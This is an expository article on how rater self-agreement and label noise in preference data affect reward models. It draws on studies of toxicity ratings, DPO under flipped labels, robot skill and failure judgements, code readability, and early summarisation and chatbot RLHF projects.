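Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, showed how to turn self-agreement into an error rate. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if asked many times. If a rater departs from it with probability f, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure, which happens with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

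f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In the memory study, r is 0.32, so f is 20%. If every change was a true reversal, about one label in five went against the rater's own usual choice.

Gordon and colleagues applied the formula to Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, with 100,696 repeat labels. On comments where about 60% of raters gave the same label, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%. Correcting for those flips turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement on such comments is a lasting difference of opinion.

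The same was true of the whole collection. The researchers scored an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label, using ROC AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against individual raters' labels, it scored 0.697 before the correction for flips and 0.734 after. If random error had caused all the disagreement, a full correction would have raised the score to 1. For web pages rated for adult content, the correction raised the ideal classifier's accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%.

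The correction is rough, however. For some Jigsaw comments, the same person had given three or more labels, so the researchers could observe that person's usual label directly. On these comments, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy on single labels and accuracy on usual labels. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues also offered a statistical method that predicts each person's label from similar people's labels. This is a poor replacement for asking the same people again. For the web pages, it estimated a flip rate of 22.6%, while actual repeats showed a rate of 5.4%.

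### Labels without a settled preference

Low self-agreement doesn't always mean carelessness. A rater may pay attention and still have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research in which people readily answered questions they had no opinion on. They sort labels into four types:

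- a non-attitude, where the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it
- a constructed preference, which the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out
- a measurement artifact, such as a misread instruction
- a genuine preference, which stays fairly stable over time and across wordings

Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the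 first time and evasive the second.

These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. Of all 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM where one participant scored both items, 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more.

One objection is that a person who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, which a Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but not for people with no preference at all or for choices that depend on wording or the order of the options. The effect on training probably depends most on what people do when they have no view. Labels chosen at random are harmless but useless, while a habit such as picking the longer answer adds a pattern to the labels.

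There is some evidence that inconsistent raters lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are, the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would improve a reward model.

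In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold on to a choice they have just made. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. This probably reflects memory and attention more than preference. The participants couldn't see both responses when they wrote their explanations, and Wu didn't test whether they would make the same choice again.

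### Two kinds of error in a simulation

With real data, it is hard to measure what each kind of error does to a model, because nobody knows the correct labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) avoided this problem in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* by simulating the data. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five correct labels and a single feature that took five possible values. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items, and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored each test twice, once against the coder's labels and once against the correct ones. By varying the amount of corruption, they created 200 versions of the coder, with kappas from 0 to 1.

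In one set of runs, the coder made random mistakes. These did little harm to the network's performance even at very low kappas, at least when the feature predicted the label well. The network scored higher against the correct labels than against the coder's, because it was often right where the coder was wrong. An ordinary test has only the coder's labels, so it would have understated the network's accuracy.

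In the other runs, the coder used the rarest of the five labels too often. The network learned to overuse it too, and this counted as correct whenever the test labels contained the same mistake. Below a certain kappa, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. This threshold was about 0.55 when the feature was a very strong guide to the label. With a moderate or strong relationship, it was at a level of kappa that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could be above 0.8, the usual standard for good reliability. A weak relationship makes the problem worse because the network has little else to learn, so copying the coder's habit raises its measured accuracy more than learning the real relationship does.

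If the interface shuffles the order of the outputs in preference pairs, raters can't easily overuse a label. They can still overuse a criterion, such as length or a confident tone, and this inflates measured accuracy in the same way.

Reidsma and Carletta suggested detecting such patterns by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels predict the other's. This works with five labels but not with two, because two coders who disagree on a binary choice always give opposite labels. A team with preference pairs could instead test whether a property of the outputs, such as their difference in length, predicts which rater chose which output.

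### How much data random error costs

Suppose that, without mistakes, raters would choose the answer with an example in 60% of comparisons. If they mistakenly reverse a random quarter of their choices, that answer wins only 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). Its lead over an even split shrinks from ten percentage points to five. Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many comparisons, because chance variation in the win rate falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons.

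In general, a flip rate of η multiplies the lead by 1 − 2η, so the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², a classical result in learning theory. If all raters have the same underlying preferences and flip each choice with the same probability, two raters agree when both flip or neither does. Their agreement rate A then satisfies 2A − 1 = (1 − 2η)², so the data needed grows as 1/(2A − 1), which for forced choices is 1/kappa.

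| Agreement rate | Flip rate | Data needed, relative to labels without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |
| 55% | 34% | 10 times |

A domain with 63% agreement therefore needs about 1.8 times as much data as one with 73%. This increase is manageable, and the amount of data needed becomes prohibitive only as agreement approaches 50%.

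The flip rate is lower than the rate of disagreement, because either rater's mistake can cause a disagreement. Studies of noisy preferences don't always distinguish the two. Wu reports 63% agreement between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The flip rate is 25% if the researchers made as many mistakes as the raters, and 37% if they made none. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy. A flip rate of 25% requires four times as much data, while one of 37% requires about fifteen times as much.

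Some training methods need the flip rate as an input. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), for example, assumes the rate is known, and in practice chooses it by trying several values on held-out data. Repeat judgements would give a more direct estimate. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a system on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with a score that depends on how much more probable a response has become than it was under the starting model.

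Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, deliberately added errors to preference labels to measure the harm to training. They generated the labels from a large reward model's scores, which they treated as the truth, and corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained a smaller language model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts or reply in a dialogue, and counted how often its outputs beat those of the starting model.

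The win rate fell faster as the error rate rose, which is roughly consistent with the formula. Ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time. By the formula, learning the same amount takes about six times as much data at a 30% error rate as it does with error-free labels, 25 times as much at 40%, and 100 times as much at 45%.

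Gao and colleagues generated errors in three ways. One flipped labels at random, and the other two made mistakes more likely when the outputs had similar scores. At equal error rates, all three did similar harm, so the researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't. But none of the three methods favored any particular kind of output, so the experiment compared only varieties of random error.

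*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded comparisons, also found that accuracy falls gradually as random error increases. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half of the training labels were random, and 53.2% when all of them were. A systematic shift in the labels did little harm, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. Such a shift, as when one rater's "slightly better" is another's "much better", changes the grades but usually not which output is preferred.

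Wu's experiments help explain why accuracy holds up so well. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, after randomly flipping up to half of the labels. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. The average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved with 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

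Random error should make a Bradley–Terry reward model less decisive long before it makes it wrong. If 90% of people prefer one response, the best-fitting score gap is 2.2. Flipping 16% of their labels reduces that share to 77% and the gap to 1.2, but the same response still scores higher. Random error can also make scores correlate more strongly with length. When Wu flipped half of the labels, which left nothing to learn, the correlation between the model's scores and response length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

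The "clean" labels in these experiments already contain errors, and the injected flips add to them. If a quarter of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, flipping a random 10% of all labels brings the error rate to 30%. If these flips reduce accuracy only slightly, that doesn't mean the first 10% of errors would have an equally small effect.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and patterned errors at equal rates. They flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF, either at random or in a pattern based on length that made shorter responses look better, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the data. They used ordinary DPO, Dr. DPO (a variant meant to tolerate wrong labels) and their own method, and measured how often the trained model favored the right response on test pairs.

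| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

For ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of the labels by length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. The individual figures are somewhat erratic, since DPO did better with 20% flipped by length than with 10%, but the difference between flipping by length and flipping at random is too large to be an accident of one run. It also contradicts the conclusion that only the rate of noise matters.

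Dr. DPO handled random errors well, but with 20% or more of the labels flipped by length it did worse than a coin toss. This is probably because it gives less weight to labels that fit the model's predictions poorly. Once the model has learned to favor short responses, the correct labels fit poorly and so get less weight. The method that Cho and colleagues propose, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily changed by small changes to the model, declined more gradually. It also did worse with length-based errors than with random ones, reaching 52.0% with 40% of the labels flipped by length and 59.8% with 40% flipped at random.

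Errors that all raters share don't lower the agreement rate, so it can't be used to detect them. Suppose raters choosing between two responses would agree perfectly if they made no mistakes. If each rater independently gets a random 10% of the choices wrong, any two raters will agree on about 82% of them. If all the raters get the same 10% wrong because they favor short responses, they will still agree on 100%.

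Errors can also cluster on certain pairs. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest score gaps or on those with the smallest. Flipping the close pairs did much more damage. The resulting model's choices differed from the clean model's on 40% of comparisons, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the clear pairs. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that errors concentrated on close pairs are no worse than others. The results probably differ because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Raters who guess on close pairs get about half of them right, which removes the signal there, but reversing every label trains the model to prefer the worse response.

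Even random guessing by annotators can harm training. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) divided items into easy ones, which everyone labels correctly, and hard ones, which everyone labels at random. Hard items tend to resemble each other, so the random labels cluster in one region of the data. A learner that tries to fit them can then misjudge easy items nearby. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman showed that for a learner that minimizes its number of mistakes, this harm shrinks as the data grows, at worst in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. For the voted perceptron, another popular algorithm, the harm could persist however much data there was.

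### Unanimous labels or more labels

If hard items cause the trouble, one remedy is to keep only the items on which raters agree. How well this works depends on the number of raters at least as much as on kappa. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give the example of two people who label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8. About 800 of the items are easy and the two people guess on the rest, so about 100 of the 900 agreements are due to chance. If five people label 1,000 items and are unanimous on only 660, kappa is lower, at about 0.64. But five guesses rarely all match, so only about 23 of those 660 agreements are due to chance, and this gives the cleaner set.

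Cleaner labels don't necessarily produce a better reward model, however. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a test of this at Meta, during the development of chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three raters judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team built three training sets from the same pool of pairs. The first contained only the pairs on which all three raters agreed. The second contained all three labels for every pair, including conflicting ones. The third contained every pair once, with the label of one randomly chosen rater.

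On each set, they trained a pointwise reward model, which scores each reply separately, and a pairwise one, which reads both replies together. They tested the models on held-out pairs with either one random rater's label or a unanimous verdict.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
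| None (baseline model) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The choice of training set made almost no difference. On the unanimous test, all three pointwise models scored about 71% and all three pairwise models scored between 72% and 73%. Conflicting labels had little effect on accuracy, as one would expect if most of the conflict was random error or taste that varied in no consistent direction.

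The choice of test mattered much more. Training improved the pointwise models by about four points on unanimous pairs, but changed their scores by only −0.1 to 1.2 points on single labels. A team with only the single-label test might have concluded that training had failed. The improvement was smaller on that test because it includes pairs on which raters split two to one. Even a model that always agrees with the majority matches a random rater's label on only two-thirds of those pairs.

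The baseline scores give a rough estimate of how many pairs were unanimous. If the baseline model did no better than chance on split pairs, about 54% of the pairs must have been unanimous for it to score 66.8% on those and 59.0% overall. That corresponds to an agreement rate of about 69%. A four-point gain on unanimous pairs would then raise the single-label test score by only about two points, which sampling error could easily hide.

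With three labels per pair and 54% of pairs kept, each unanimous training pair takes between five and six labels. The set with one random label per pair needed a third of the labeling and produced equally accurate models. A developer with a fixed budget for training labels would probably do better to label three times as many pairs once each and save repeated labels for the test set. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not carry over from engagement, which is a matter of taste, to tasks that demand factual precision.

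## Physical skill and code quality

Some results in robotics and programming can be checked directly, such as whether a robot lands on its feet or a program passes its tests. These results should help raters agree, and they let researchers check labels against something other than more opinions. But they don't capture every difference in quality. Two robots can both get nuts onto a plate while one scatters a few across the table, and two working programs can differ greatly in how easy they are for another programmer to understand.

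### A backflip from 900 comparisons

An early form of RLHF trained simulated robots and Atari players instead of chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Raters chose the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A reward model learned to score each moment of a clip, and each clip's total score went into the Bradley–Terry formula. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the difference. The robot trained on the reward model's scores while raters continued to judge new clips of its behavior.

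In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the simulator had no scoring rule. The researchers compared the clips themselves, and after 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. Writing a scoring rule for the backflip by hand took two hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. The experiment shows how few labels a clear goal can require, but it is weaker evidence about agreement because the raters had designed the experiment and knew what they wanted to see.

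Eight standard robotics tasks provide better evidence about label quality, because each came with a known scoring rule. Christiano and colleagues could compare human labels with synthetic ones, which always favored the clip with the higher true score. Most of the human labels came from contractors, who had read one or two sentences about the task and typically answered in three to five seconds. With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Depending on the task, a human label was 50% to 100% as useful as a synthetic one. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and they often matched 40% fewer synthetic labels.

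These ratios roughly indicate how noisy the labels were. If random error explained the whole difference, human labels half as useful as synthetic ones would imply a flip rate of about 15% and 75% agreement between raters, and human labels that match a synthetic set 40% smaller would imply 11% and 80%. However, the robotics figures come from only one run per task with human labels, and the contractors departed from the scoring rule in ways that weren't random errors. On a task with a four-legged robot, human labels beat synthetic ones, apparently because raters were told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

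The original scoring rules penalized large twisting forces at the joints, which a viewer can't see, so the researchers removed that penalty. This must have brought the human labels closer to the true score. Their choice of clips probably moved the labels further from it, since they sent raters the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. Even when the behavior is visible, raters may all make the same mistake if the camera angle is poor, as happened in a grasping task where they misjudged depth.

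### Ranking people's skill from video

Doughty, Damen and Mayol-Cuevas (2017), in *Who's Better?*, trained a model to judge which of two people had performed a task more skillfully. Their collection, later named EPIC-Skills, includes videos of people rolling pizza dough, copying a picture and moving beans with chopsticks. For each pair of videos, four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, had to choose the one that showed more skill. The researchers treated a pair as having a right answer only if all four workers agreed, and tested the model only on those pairs.

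The table also gives the agreement rate between two workers that these figures imply, if the workers chose independently.

| Task | Pairs with all four in agreement | Implied agreement between two workers | Model accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dough rolling | 34% | 62–64% | 79.4% |
| Drawing (two pictures) | 62% and 68% | 78–83% | 83.2% |
| Chopsticks | 69% | 82–84% | 71.5% |

Agreement among the workers doesn't predict which tasks the model is more accurate on. They agreed far less about dough than about chopsticks, yet the model was eight points more accurate on dough.

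The filter could explain this by itself. It discarded two-thirds of the dough pairs and less than a third of the chopstick pairs, so the disagreement about dough didn't lower its test accuracy. If the model had done no better than chance on the discarded pairs, its accuracy against one worker's label over all pairs would be about 60% for dough, 65% for chopsticks and 72% for drawing. Dough would come last, as its low agreement would suggest. The assumption is harsh, since a model probably does a little better than chance on some contested pairs, but it is enough to reverse the order of dough and chopsticks.

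The remaining pairs were probably the easier ones. Among them, the model correctly ordered nearly all of the videos that were far apart in the ranking, and made most of its mistakes on close neighbors. The verdicts on these pairs also seem to have been fairly consistent. Doughty and colleagues looked for circular verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found only one.

Drawing may also look easier than it is because the model could have scored well partly by learning who draws well. Only four people made the drawings, with five attempts at each picture, and a test pair could include a video from a training pair. The dough videos, by contrast, showed 33 people.

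For three surgical tasks in the same study, the researchers labeled pairs using a single expert's scores and excluded only ties. The 95% to 96% of pairs reported as "consistent" are therefore those the expert scored differently, not those on which several raters agreed. The model's accuracy was lowest on surgery, at 70.2%. Because the researchers kept nearly every pair, the surgical data include many close calls that the filter would have removed if four people had judged them.

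### Real robots

Judging a real robot takes a lot of work because somebody has to run it. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread that work over seven universities. An evaluator set up a scene, chose a task and ran two control systems one after the other without knowing which was which. The evaluator then scored each from 0 to 100 for progress on the task, picked the better one and explained why. The project collected 612 comparisons of seven systems. Evaluators were free to decide what "better" meant, but only one judged each comparison, so the data can't show how often two evaluators would agree.

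In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used these evaluations to test three reward models that score robot videos. They counted how often each model ranked two runs in the same order as the evaluator, leaving out pairs the evaluator had scored equally. Accuracy was between 72% and 77% for picking up and placing objects, in the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and between 52% and 62% for using tools.

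This decline could occur because the models are worse at judging complicated tasks or because the evaluators' scores are less reliable there. Tian and colleagues argue for the first explanation. The models learned mostly from successful runs, and they kept giving rising scores while a robot knocked a lid into a bowl or spilled nuts beside a plate. When the researchers gave one of the models failed runs with scores for each moment, its accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10%. The test labels stayed the same, so at least part of the gap came from the model.

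It is unknown how much of the rest comes from the evaluators, who had also watched the robot in person and may have noticed things that the cameras missed. The test labels are also an odd choice, because RoboArena's instructions define the 0–100 score as progress towards the goal, while the reward models are criticised for rewarding progress and overlooking clumsy or unsafe execution. If the evaluators followed the instructions closely, the test would partly miss the fault it was meant to expose.

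*RoboGaze* (2026) supplies the agreement figures that RoboArena lacks, though for a different kind of video. Its clips come from robot world models, which generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to. Two people independently marked the failures in each of 914 clips. Their kappa for whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 overall, but it depended on the length of the clip and on the kind of failure:

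| Clips or failures | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.77 |
| 15–40 seconds | 0.71 |
| 40–80 seconds | 0.67 |
| Over 80 seconds | 0.63 |
| Failures of task progress | 0.79 |
| Failures of visual quality | 0.58 |

These figures cover the whole collection, so removing difficult clips can't explain them. Raters agreed more about whether the robot was completing its task than about how good the video looked. Agreement may fall with length because a long video gives raters more to weigh. Doughty, Mayol-Cuevas and Damen (2019), in *The Pros and Cons*, noted that skill can vary within a long video and that parts of it may be irrelevant. Some of the fall could also be an artifact of kappa, if nearly every long clip contains a failure.

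*RoboGaze* also found that ranking the kinds of failure by how much people agreed on them gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well models did. This is some of the most direct support in robotics for the idea that agreement predicts accuracy. It doesn't show that disagreement causes the models' errors, because subtle flaws are hard for both people and models.

Careful criteria can produce high agreement even when the cases are not easy. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded runs as high, medium or low quality and reached a kappa of 0.85. They graded only runs in which the robot had succeeded, so obvious failures did not raise the agreement. The researchers had written the criteria beforehand, and grading mostly meant counting events. When the task was to move one object near another, for example, a medium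 grade allowed at most one collision with other objects or one drop. A reward model trained on these grades would learn this particular definition of quality.

Agreement was also high for robots' written answers about a scene. In *R^3* (2026), three people scored 100 answers, and each person matched the majority score 94.7% of the time on average. Three vision-language models, which take images and text, matched it 90% to 93% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the people, because each person's own score counted toward the majority. If the raters never split three ways, pairs of raters agreed on about 89% of answers on average. A fourth person would then match the majority roughly 89% to 94% of the time, a range that includes the models' results.

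Many robot reward models use few human judgements or none. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each made 50 comparisons on each of two simulated tasks (pressing a button and opening a door). *CLIFT* (2026) uses a small set of human comparisons only to choose among candidate rewards from a vision-language model. *Robometer* (2026) generates its comparisons from existing robot recordings without collecting further human preferences.

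Labels from a model can be inconsistent too. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) had a model score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores contradicted the direct comparison in 20% of the training pairs, and the comparisons were closer to human judgements than the scores were. The best of the 22 models in *RoboReward* (2026), which uses the same five-point scale, was off by 0.665 points on average. Whether that error is small depends on how much two people's scores would differ.

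For some robot behavior, there may be no single right answer to agree on. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asks people which actions a robot should take in a social situation and treats differences between their answers as preferences to learn. To estimate noise, the researchers show the same person the same situation again.

### Code that works and code that reads well

Tests can largely determine whether code is correct, so a developer can often get correctness labels without raters. Readability, style and design still need human judgement, and preference data often mixes them with correctness. For the code in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited raters with software engineering experience and told them to consider comments and coding style as well as the usual criteria. Each rater gave one overall preference, so the kappa of 0.897, which filtering had already raised, can't distinguish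 agreement about bugs from agreement about comments.

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2010), Buse and Weimer asked 120 computer science students to rate the readability of 100 fragments of Java code from 1 to 5, and deliberately left "readable" undefined. To separate readability from the difficulty of the underlying problem, they used fragments that averaged fewer than eight lines and had little context. They kept all the fragments, including the controversial ones.

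They then trained classifiers on simple features, such as line length and the number of names per line, to predict whether a fragment's average rating was above or below 3.14. The best classifiers were right 75% to 80% of the time. One of them also produced a continuous readability score, whose rank correlation with the students' average ratings was 0.71. The typical student's ratings correlated with that average at only 0.55. Buse and Weimer concluded that their metric was "just as good" as a human.

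The model predicted the students' average score better than a typical student did, with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.56. It did worse on kappa, which requires the exact score to match the most common one, reaching 0.07 compared with the students' 0.18. Its correlation was also far below the highest it could have reached. If the students were equally reliable, two of them would correlate with each other at only about 0.31, but the average of 120 would be so stable that a perfect model could reach 0.99.

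The number of raters therefore changes how learnable readability appears. The same model would have a correlation of only about 0.35 with a single student's ratings. The blog post *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* (2012) found the same contrast, with very little agreement between individual students but good agreement between rankings averaged by year of study.

Raters seem to agree slightly more as they gain experience. In Buse and Weimer's study, the ratings of third- and fourth-year students correlated at about 0.6 with their group's average, compared with less than 0.5 for first-year students, though graduate students did not follow this trend. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) asked developers about Java code written by a language model. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate developers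 and 0.16 among advanced ones, so even the advanced developers agreed only slightly more than chance.

Before comparing existing readability models with these developers, the researchers removed the fragments without a clear majority because they saw no point in testing a model against a verdict that people couldn't reach. This is sensible for a test of majority accuracy, but the result covers only code that people found relatively easy to classify.

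A follow-up by the same team, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), recruited Java developers with similar backgrounds and found much more agreement. It also gives separate figures for different aspects of the code:

| Aspect | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Readability overall | 0.78 |
| Length | 0.78 |
| Conformity to style guides | 0.70 |
| Use of familiar patterns | 0.53 |
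| Visual organization | Not significant |

Developers agreed more on length and on conformity to a written style guide, which they could check the code against. They agreed less on whether the code used familiar patterns, the aspect closest to a judgement of design. The developers' similar backgrounds may explain why agreement was so much higher than in the earlier study, but the two studies used different statistics, and a set of fragments with a wider range of quality would also raise measured agreement. If shared background is the reason, a reward model trained on such a group's preferences might predict them better than it predicts other developers' preferences.

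### Predicting one developer's view

In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can predict which code an individual developer will find readable. They used the 120 students' ratings and a second set, in which nine computer science students each rated the same 200 longer pieces of Java code. They reduced the ratings to "unreadable", "neutral" and "readable", and kept every piece of code.

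An ideal model that always gave the most common label would match individual ratings 64% of the time for the nine raters and 47% for the 120 students. The figure for the nine is probably a little high, because each rater's own vote helps decide which label is most common. The table compares this ideal with two real models on the nine raters' labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Average F1 | Share of "unreadable" ratings found |
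|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, same answer for everyone | 64% | 0.53 | 42% |
| Model based on code features | 58% | 0.39 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.35 | 13% |

The feature-based model's accuracy is within six points of the ceiling, which suggests that disagreement between raters accounts for most of its errors. But the model reaches this accuracy largely by predicting "readable", the most common label. It finds only 17% of the code that individual raters called unreadable, while the ideal model finds 42%. A better model could therefore help a developer who wants warnings about bad code much more than the accuracy figures suggest.

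If the remaining disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste, a model should do better when given some of a developer's own ratings. Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o three such ratings as examples, but it did no better than the feature-based model. Its average F1 was 0.38 against 0.39 for the nine raters, and 0.34 to 0.35 against 0.37 for the 120 students. Three examples are very few, so this is weak evidence that personal taste in code can't be learned.

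The researchers suspected that the labels were unreliable, so they took 384 pairs of fragments from each collection and checked whether any difference in the code could explain a single developer's ratings of each pair. They found no rational explanation for 32% of the pairs rated by the 120 students and 23% of those rated by the nine. Vitale and colleagues point out that such errors largely cancel out in an average rating but not in a model of one person.

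Nobody rated the same code twice, so these percentages aren't rates of self-agreement. They depend on whether the researchers could think of a reason. Two researchers initially disagreed on 6% of the pairs from the larger group of students and 15% of those from the smaller one. In one example, a student rated a fragment "neutral" and a similar one "readable", which could be a single step on the original five-point scale. Some apparent contradictions may reflect a taste that the researchers didn't recognize.

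## Helpfulness, tone and creative writing

No test can settle whether an answer is helpful, a message is polite or a story is good, so reward models for these qualities can learn only from people's opinions. In early work on helpfulness, reward models agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did. This pattern is much weaker when a model's training labels didn't cover the kind of writing or taste it has to judge.

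### Summaries and chatbot answers, 2020–2022

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between several groups when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts in 2020. Two raters agreed on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On a smaller set, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 73% figure has a standard error of four points, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed, so they could apparently resolve most of their disagreements by talking.

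They also compared raters and reward models on four sets of pairs. One system wrote both summaries in each pair, which makes these comparisons harder than most. The last column shows how often the joint choice of a group of raters matched the choice of a rater outside the group.

| Author of both summaries | Two raters | Smaller reward model and a rater | Larger reward model and a rater | Group of raters and another rater |
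|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, Reddit posts | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Large model, Reddit posts | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Large model trained on human feedback, Reddit posts | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| Large model, news articles | 66.9% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 74.5% |

The larger reward model's accuracy was within about two points of the agreement rate on all four sets, including the news articles, which it had never trained on. As the last column shows, a group of raters predicted another person's choice two to eight points better than a single rater did, and a better reward model could presumably have done the same.

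Agreement was lowest, at 60.4%, on summaries from the system trained on human feedback, probably because most of them were good in similar ways. That figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly six points, but the reward models' accuracy fell too. A reward model has to judge pairs of such summaries late in training, so an agreement rate measured at the start of a project may overstate agreement at the end.

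A model can also reach fairly high accuracy with a simple rule. On the news articles, always choosing the longer summary would have matched a rater 62.4% of the time, four points less than the larger reward model. That model had learned too strong a preference for length. When people edited summaries to improve them, it preferred the improved version 89% of the time if the edit made the summary longer, as often as human judges did. If the edit made the summary shorter, it preferred the improved version 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the human judges.

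Ouyang and colleagues reported that the people who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy. The models did slightly worse on raters whose labels they hadn't trained on. With 72.6% agreement, the ceiling on accuracy could be as high as 84%, so the models may still have had room to improve.

The third early project, described in Bai and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), was Anthropic's first large collection of chatbot comparisons. Its often-quoted 63% is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, so it should be compared with the 77% from the summaries project, not with the 72% or 72.6% between raters. Stiennon's team had trained its raters to share the researchers' standards and gave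 them regular feedback. Bai's team mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and chose which ones to keep working with based on how well they wrote in the conversations. The 14-point difference probably comes partly from these policies and partly from the subject, since people have more to disagree about in open-ended conversations than in short summaries.

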